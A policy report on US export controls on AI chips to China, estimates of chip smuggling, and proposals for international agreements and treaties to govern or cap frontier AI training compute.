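The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The newer Blackwell chips remain restricted.

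Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed H200 applications one by one, and a 25% tariff applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals overstate what China received, since EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials marked the entries "Approved, not shipped".

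Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped without giving a reason, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. By then, Beijing was limiting H200 imports more tightly than US export controls were, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that stockpile roughly equals all the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

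The newest American rule closes a different route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, makes three main changes:

- Sellers need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
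- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the required reports are made.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a company in a restricted country falls outside the controls.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres already serving such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

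Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to around 760 H100s. At 30% of their rated speed, these chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 85 days, but would need about seven years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is strict, since OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much hardware at the end of 2025.

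Sellers and data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. In effect, this makes identity checks compulsory for a large part of the foreign cloud market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that Washington needed such checks even to enforce its existing controls. But the purpose is still to deny compute to Chinese developers, and a developer gains no right to more of it by testing its models carefully.

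### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the low end of the range has fairly direct support, but the rest depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

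Two other kinds of evidence support this. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are harder to dismiss. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is large.

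If the smuggling estimates are right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, not much more than OpenAI alone. So although the controls failed to stop a lot of smuggling, they may still have held China back a great deal. Ansari notes that Belfield judged them "mostly successful" in 2024. That now seems somewhat generous.

### Nvidia before the Senate

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

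Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He listed new compliance posts, a board committee on export controls and a technology for detecting smuggling called Fleet Intelligence, but gave no figures on what the technology had found. He conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

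In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) found the Nvidia chief executive's answers evasive on the main question of how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. If so, vetting the first buyer isn't enough, because the maker can't track a chip after a customer resells it. A register or a location check would address that weakness. McGuire concludes more broadly that a government shouldn't leave enforcement to private companies, which resembles the complaint about voluntary pledges.

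### The defence bill

Congress has attached chip measures to the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. McGuire expected three of them to become law by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so the president couldn't relax them alone. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are a generation behind its most advanced ones.

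In November, negotiators were also discussing whether to include the Chip Security Act in the same bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose among methods such as location checks and periodic audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for "periodic" inspections. The objection is sound, because an audit that a smuggler can predict is much less useful than a random one.

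Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills on the day Huang testified (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). So Congress may well bind chip sellers before it binds frontier developers, probably because rivalry with China unites the parties more easily than AI safety does.

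### Does denial slow China or help its chipmakers?

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. On this view, every sale Washington blocks sends money and customers to Huawei, which then improves faster. Supporters of controls reply that China wants its own chip industry anyway, and that selling it Nvidia chips would only give it more compute in the meantime.

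For now, Beijing's response to the H200 favours supporters of the controls. When Washington offered the chips, China's government held most of them back, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Easier sales evidently did not persuade it to keep relying on American chips. Huang's side can reply that four years of controls had already made Beijing distrust American supply, and there is no way to test what it would have done without them.

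Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two serious obstacles that China's chipmakers still face: controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. The smuggling supports this, since buyers would be unlikely to take the legal risk if they could get equally good chips at home. Controls on chips and controls on equipment also seem to have different effects, because blocking chip sales gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, while blocking equipment makes it harder for them to meet that demand.

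Chinese models are less far behind than Chinese hardware. China's best open-weight model is only about half a year behind the leaders in cyber capabilities. Scarce hardware may have pushed Chinese developers towards efficient methods, and learning from American models probably helped too. Denying China chips has therefore most likely slowed its progress, but by months rather than years so far. Chip restrictions may matter more as inference grows, because a country with few chips can run fewer copies of even a good model.

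### Rivalry and safety cooperation

Belfield sees the controls as the beginnings of a regime in which countries get access to chips in return for accepting international oversight. The controls have already created some of what such a regime needs, including licensing offices, definitions of covered chips and experience of how buyers evade the rules.

However, the present controls depend mainly on nationality, and a reward has to depend on behaviour. If a Chinese developer can't earn more chips by being careful, the controls give it no reason to be careful. They also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any American safety proposal, especially one that involves tracking chips, is another attempt to stay ahead. That suspicion would be reasonable, since the November rule's stated purpose is to protect American national security and foreign policy interests.

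The H200 episode weakens Belfield's idea in another way. Trump did bargain with chips, and Beijing then declined most of them. The latest chips might be more tempting, but any such offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. If Washington wants to trade access for safety commitments, it probably has more to offer now than it will in five years.

### Power over other people's hardware

The simpler mechanisms pose manageable privacy problems. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, and a meter can report a total without revealing the model or the data. Identity checks are more intrusive because they disclose who is buying compute and why, which companies may treat as a trade secret. Verifying what a training run contains is harder. Protected hardware can in principle confirm facts about a computation without exposing it, but Ansari found in April 2026 that current versions did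 not support work spread over many AI chips, which every frontier training run requires.

Controls added to a chip can themselves be attacked. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protected areas of Intel's processors. A flaw in a location check might let some smuggled chips go unnoticed, but a flaw in a remote off-switch could let a criminal or a hostile state shut down computing for everyone, including hospitals and banks. Some flaws would also be permanent. Petrie's design builds its signature check into the circuitry, so replacing a broken method would mean replacing the chips. This is a practical worry because, as McGuire notes, the National Security Agency and large technology companies warned in early December that advances in AI were putting current encryption at risk.

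Location checks look inexpensive, but the cost of features built into the chip is uncertain. Lost trust may be a bigger problem than the expense. If a foreign government bought chips that the US could switch off, the US could disable systems used by that country's hospitals, companies and army. That government would have good reason to buy from Huawei instead. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

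Petrie and colleagues suggest dividing the power by requiring all or a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve licences. If every member must approve, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing. If a majority is enough, a large bloc can shut down a minority's chips. The designers would also have to decide what happens when a government doesn't answer. Letting chips keep running would make it easy to avoid control by staying silent, but stopping them would mean that a diplomatic quarrel or a broken communications link causes a shutdown.

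## Kinds of international agreement and what states have signed

If several governments are to control chip licences together, they first have to agree on who may refuse a licence and on what grounds. Such an agreement can take very different forms. Five of them come up in debates about frontier AI:

- A **political declaration** is a statement of shared aims without legal force.
- A **framework convention** is a binding treaty that sets general duties and a procedure for settling the details later.
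- **Shared standards** are common tests or rules that each state in a group applies through its own law.
- In a **non-proliferation bargain**, states promise not to acquire a dangerous technology and accept inspection, and in return get help with its peaceful uses.
- A **treaty with limits and inspection** caps or forbids an activity for every party, including the strongest, and gives inspectors the right to check.

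| Form | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nobody legally | General aims | Journalists and researchers | Embarrassment |
| Framework convention | States that ratify it | General duties, with details to follow | A meeting of the parties, mostly from national reports | Diplomatic pressure |
| Shared standards | States in the group, and companies that sell there | Common tests or rules | National regulators, sometimes audited by a joint body | Loss of recognition or market access |
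| Non-proliferation bargain | Mainly states that don't have the technology | Not acquiring the dangerous form of it | International inspectors | Suppliers cut off access |
| Treaty with limits | Every party | Staying below the limit | Inspectors and the parties' own intelligence services | Sanctions, or other parties leave |

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give three reasons why researchers want international agreements as well as national laws. The hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. And competition between states can lead them to neglect safety, much as competition between developers does. But they note that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The draft treaties that would cap training compute belong in the bottom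 row of the table, and no government has signed one.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the network of institutes

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but accepted no duty to take any specific action.

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. In January 2025 the British institute published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from 33 countries. Britain already had a government team working on frontier AI, so its institute would probably have appeared anyway. Bletchley did more to bring about the report and the later summits.

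In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a second declaration. China did not sign. The main result was a network of national safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members have since tested models together, starting with Llama 3.1. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

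The network is the nearest thing to shared standards for frontier models, but so far its members share only testing methods. It can't demand access that its members lack in their own countries. Belfield hoped that the network would gradually become an international agency that would write safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them and eventually try out data centre inspections.

### The Council of Europe's convention

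The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A signature changes almost nothing in a state's own law until that state ratifies the treaty.

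Even if every signatory ratified the convention, it would do little to regulate frontier models. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to deal with other private activity, which includes nearly all of frontier developers' work. It excludes national defence. The parties meet regularly to review how they are carrying it out. They could in principle negotiate a protocol on frontier models, but a separate treaty might be no harder to agree.

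### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal supported by 18 other countries and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The original supporters included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

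Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed too. Governments and companies made three main promises:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- They will ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers will also be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
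- They will share information about serious incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The Canadian and Dutch governments published versions of the Paris declaration that differ in signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra governments. Only the Dutch version includes verification among the urgent priorities on which participants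 agreed.

Who did not sign matters more than these discrepancies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer signed either. The text contains no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway supported both the September appeal and the Paris Call. These governments wanted mandatory testing in September, but in Paris developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The companies' participation seems to have led to a weaker commitment on testing, although the Paris promise about shutting models down is more specific than anything in the September text.

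It is too early to see much effect. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators within about a week, but such agreements usually take longer than that to negotiate, and OpenAI had also promised external audits in the White House accord.

### What the United Nations is doing

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Neither can give orders to a state or a company. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence.

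The day before, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres had urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also wants governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

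A "framework" could be anything from a declaration to a treaty. In the Security Council speech, Guterres asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but a "framework" for frontier AI. He may have chosen the looser word because a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. It is still a long time in AI development. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a framework finished on time will apply to models trained with about five times as much compute as those its drafters had in mind.

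### The Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

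These aims don't yet amount to an agreement that anyone could break, because they don't specify which developers they cover, how much access the experts would get or what would happen to a company that refused. The AI Security Institute may supply some of these specifics, as it promised to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

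The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because both leading AI powers belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either can weaken the text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham hopes Britain can act as an honest broker. But the leaders will not meet until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

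### China and the United States

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. The proposal is attractive to states that fear dependence on a few American companies. It would also give China more influence over the rules. An organisation built around access and cooperation would not necessarily inspect training runs.

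American policy has mostly gone the other way. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Washington prefers to work with chosen partners, and in November 2026 it joined nine countries, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, in the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*), which resembles the aim of supplier states in a non-proliferation bargain.

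U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was valuable and easy to make, since neither country wanted to give up that control. A limit on frontier training would require both to give up something they want, and each would need to check that the other was complying.

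### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the institution people invoke most often. Its inspectors help enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency account for their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

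The arrangement worked partly because uranium and plutonium are scarce, physical and hard to produce. The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and many countries that could have built one felt safe enough under an ally's protection. The arrangement has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left and built a bomb, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991.

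AI chips share these physical features, so Belfield proposes that only countries with certified national regulation be allowed to import the best ones. Like the IAEA, the proposed agency would also promote research and share benefits, giving countries a reason to join besides fear of losing supplies.

The comparison gets weaker when an inspector has to decide what quantity is dangerous. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount hardly changes. About 22,000 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, about 7,300 could get the same result a year later. Plutonium also has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it without removing any chips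 from the building.

The NPT also puts most of its inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons. The most powerful AI models come from the United States and China, so under a close copy of the treaty, inspectors would check nearly every country except those with the most dangerous projects. Belfield's version could avoid this, because the United States imports most of its chips from Taiwan and would need certification too. But the US government would have to agree to a rule that could cut off its own companies' chip supply.

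### The aviation model

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well each state supervises its airlines. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but other states can enforce the standards by refusing to let in planes from a country with poor supervision. American regulators, for example, don't allow airlines to start new routes to the United States if their home country fails the regulators' safety assessment.

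Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in 2023. An international body would certify whether each country's regulation met common standards, and members would refuse to trade AI products or their inputs with countries that failed. Access to the American and European markets is very valuable, so the threat would be credible against companies that sell their models openly.

Aircraft have to land somewhere, but open-weight models cross borders freely, and models that a developer uses only internally never reach a market. Aviation also has decades of engineering knowledge and a strong tradition of publishing crash investigations, both of which AI still lacks. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. An AI body modelled on aviation's could sensibly start with incident investigations and security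 standards, where the knowledge is better, and add tests of dangerous abilities as those tests improve.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member has since joined, and the parties have phased out about 99% of those chemicals. The protocol grew out of a framework convention signed two years earlier, which contained almost no specific duties.

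The Montreal Protocol dealt with several problems that an AI agreement would also face. Parties restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. The parties can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all parties, without waiting for each parliament to ratify a new treaty. This would be very useful for a compute ceiling, which has to fall as algorithms improve.

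The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A few companies made most of the chemicals, much as a few make AI chips, but the chemical makers found substitutes they could sell instead. The only substitute for a frontier model is another model about as capable. Scientists could also measure the damage to the ozone layer, while the worst harms from AI are still forecasts on which experts disagree. The protocol is therefore a good guide to writing an AI agreement but does little to show how willing states will be to sign one.

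### Who gets to write the rules

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most AI hardware, because about 82% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to those two countries. Two governments can also negotiate faster than all 193 UN member states. But people elsewhere bear some of the risk. The incidents of 2026 included a hijacked German website and a break-in at an Australian government healthcare database, and most countries have no frontier developer to regulate in response. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres argues that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it.

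Smaller states also want the benefits of AI. At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies fund regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. An agreement that only restricted frontier development would give these countries some protection but could preserve the leading states' advantage. Sharing compute, test results and early warnings would make the agreement a better deal for poorer countries, and would cost the leading states little compared with what they spend on AI.

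Some smaller states have bargaining power. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Small states can also propose treaties that larger ones later take up. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the United States and the Soviet Union later wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

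A universal forum has the best claim to speak for everyone, but it gives reluctant governments many chances to delay. The three historical models all started with fewer members and grew. The Soviet Union didn't join ICAO until 1970, and only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on its first day. States joined later because membership brought them air routes, trade or money.

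This history supports having a small group of states write binding rules first, while the UN panel gives all countries a common source of evidence. The group would have to include the states with the most important AI developers, and other states would need a practical reason to join. The Paris Call includes neither the United States nor China, and governments lose nothing by staying out of it.

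## Proposed treaties to limit frontier training

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would limit AI training, some detailed enough to include deadlines for registering chips. Some would halt training above a set amount of compute, some would allow it with permission, and others would only slow it down.

### A halt above 10²⁴ FLOP

The most detailed draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has 15 articles with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that ability, the treaty would presume that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

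Some proponents of treaties to limit frontier training start from the view, which they say many experts share, that future AI has about a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue human interests or can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, so the limits should be low, apply in every country and last until safety research catches up.

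The 10% figure is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. But a government could reasonably act on a risk much smaller than 10% if everyone could die.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval.
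- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, further training above 10²³ FLOP is forbidden.

These limits are very low. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs just under $1 million, and a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $9,400. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, and many university projects would need signatures from two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling to allow for future improvements in algorithms, and they call their numbers guesses that need more study.

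People could keep using existing models, including those trained far above the ceiling. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would supervise that body, and each member could veto its decisions.

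### Why the draft counts clusters of 16 chips

Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many, but a cluster of this size is tiny by the industry's standards. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would perform:

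16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year

A small hidden cluster would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. On either estimate, such a cluster would be a slow way to break the main ban.

The same cluster could break the limit on modifying existing models much sooner, reaching 10²³ FLOP in about six months on the first set of assumptions and about ten weeks on the second. This gap matters because anyone can already download open-weight models trained well above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which would double those times but not close the gap.

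### Why the draft restricts research

If algorithms improved threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today after about four years. The limit on cluster size would have to fall at the same rate, reaching a single H100 in two and a half years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

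The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training over many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

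### Other ceilings

Some proposals set an even lower limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that would ban AI development above a fixed amount of compute. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed many such proposals, report the limit as 10²¹ FLOP. That is about half the compute Belfield estimates for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

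Miotti also co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It too relies on training compute, which Miotti and the other contributors think is easier to monitor than the number of parameters.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) gives an example with a much higher ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP. The US government would first ask companies to stop any larger run if they were based in the United States, did business there or used American-made chips. Companies operating in the United States would also register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

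The proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute used for Grok 4. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the ceiling about five months after passing Grok 4's level. The ceiling would therefore prevent the next jump in scale without affecting today's models.

Aguirre adds a second limit, of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, on how fast an AI system may run. This equals about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. Without this limit, a developer could train a permitted model and then run it with enormous computing power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible under both limits, but he expects the limits to prevent a runaway superintelligence.

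The two drafts also count training differently. Aguirre's method leaves out trial models that people examine and discard, while Scher and colleagues count large automated searches for better training settings. A developer that ran 50 trials and kept one could therefore report a much smaller total under Aguirre's method.

In *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the essay, Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. A prohibition needs a sharp definition. It should also be international, because a developer could escape a national ban by moving abroad. Governments can manage less dangerous systems through institutions that make finer judgements.

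In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the means of halting training, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". It would combine limits built into chips, records of who owns and uses them, and legal controls on production and export. Each chip could issue a receipt for its part of a calculation, so that auditors could add up the total. A developer might still evade the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones. Governments could also set quotas for chip production, much as the United States does for controlled drugs.

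The proposal's method for updating the training limit is useful for other treaties too. The limit falls when a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less compute. It is therefore based on measured progress instead of a forecast, but it can fall only after someone has built the more efficient model.

### Permission instead of prohibition

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow developers to train above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would check the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

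Today's tests cannot certify a model as safe, so the effect of a treaty limiting frontier training depends on whether developers must prove safety or governments must prove danger. Scholefield and colleagues describe both approaches. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and recommends tests whose results would persuade the public, such as a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. An inconclusive trial would let development continue under Righetti's approach but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's, so a licensing treaty that required proof of safety could in practice become a halt.

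Belfield starts with national rules that would require developers to notify their government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The rules would later require a risk assessment too, and might eventually require approval, as for a rocket launch. Smaller runs would need no advance notice, but the resulting models would still undergo tests before release. A country could import the best chips only if an international agency approved its rules.

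The last institution Belfield proposes is a joint AI project of the United States, its allies and private companies, which could gradually take over frontier training. Belfield thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than competing company or national projects. But agreements with rival states come only in the joint project's final phase, so until then it might give China a reason to speed up its own project.

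Other proposals would reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge, another author of *A Narrow Path*, would set it at 10²³ FLOP and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single laboratory would end the race between companies, but the plan's success would depend on how well member states controlled the laboratory.

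### A slower frontier

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on compute without limits on research would slow progress but not stop it, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke imagines a treaty between China and the NATO countries that raises the ceiling in steps as the world becomes better prepared. A treaty could also include limits like those Lifland and colleagues propose for American companies, such as a minimum age for models that do AI research.

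Slowing frontier training sacrifices less than halting it and makes it easier to change course. But it gives less protection if the danger appears suddenly, because any step up might produce a model nobody can control.

### One training run under six designs

Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Six designs would treat a new run of that size very differently.

| Design | Its limits, in training FLOP | What happens to the run |
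|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Ban above 10²¹ | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval from 10²²; ban above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, at 38 times the limit |
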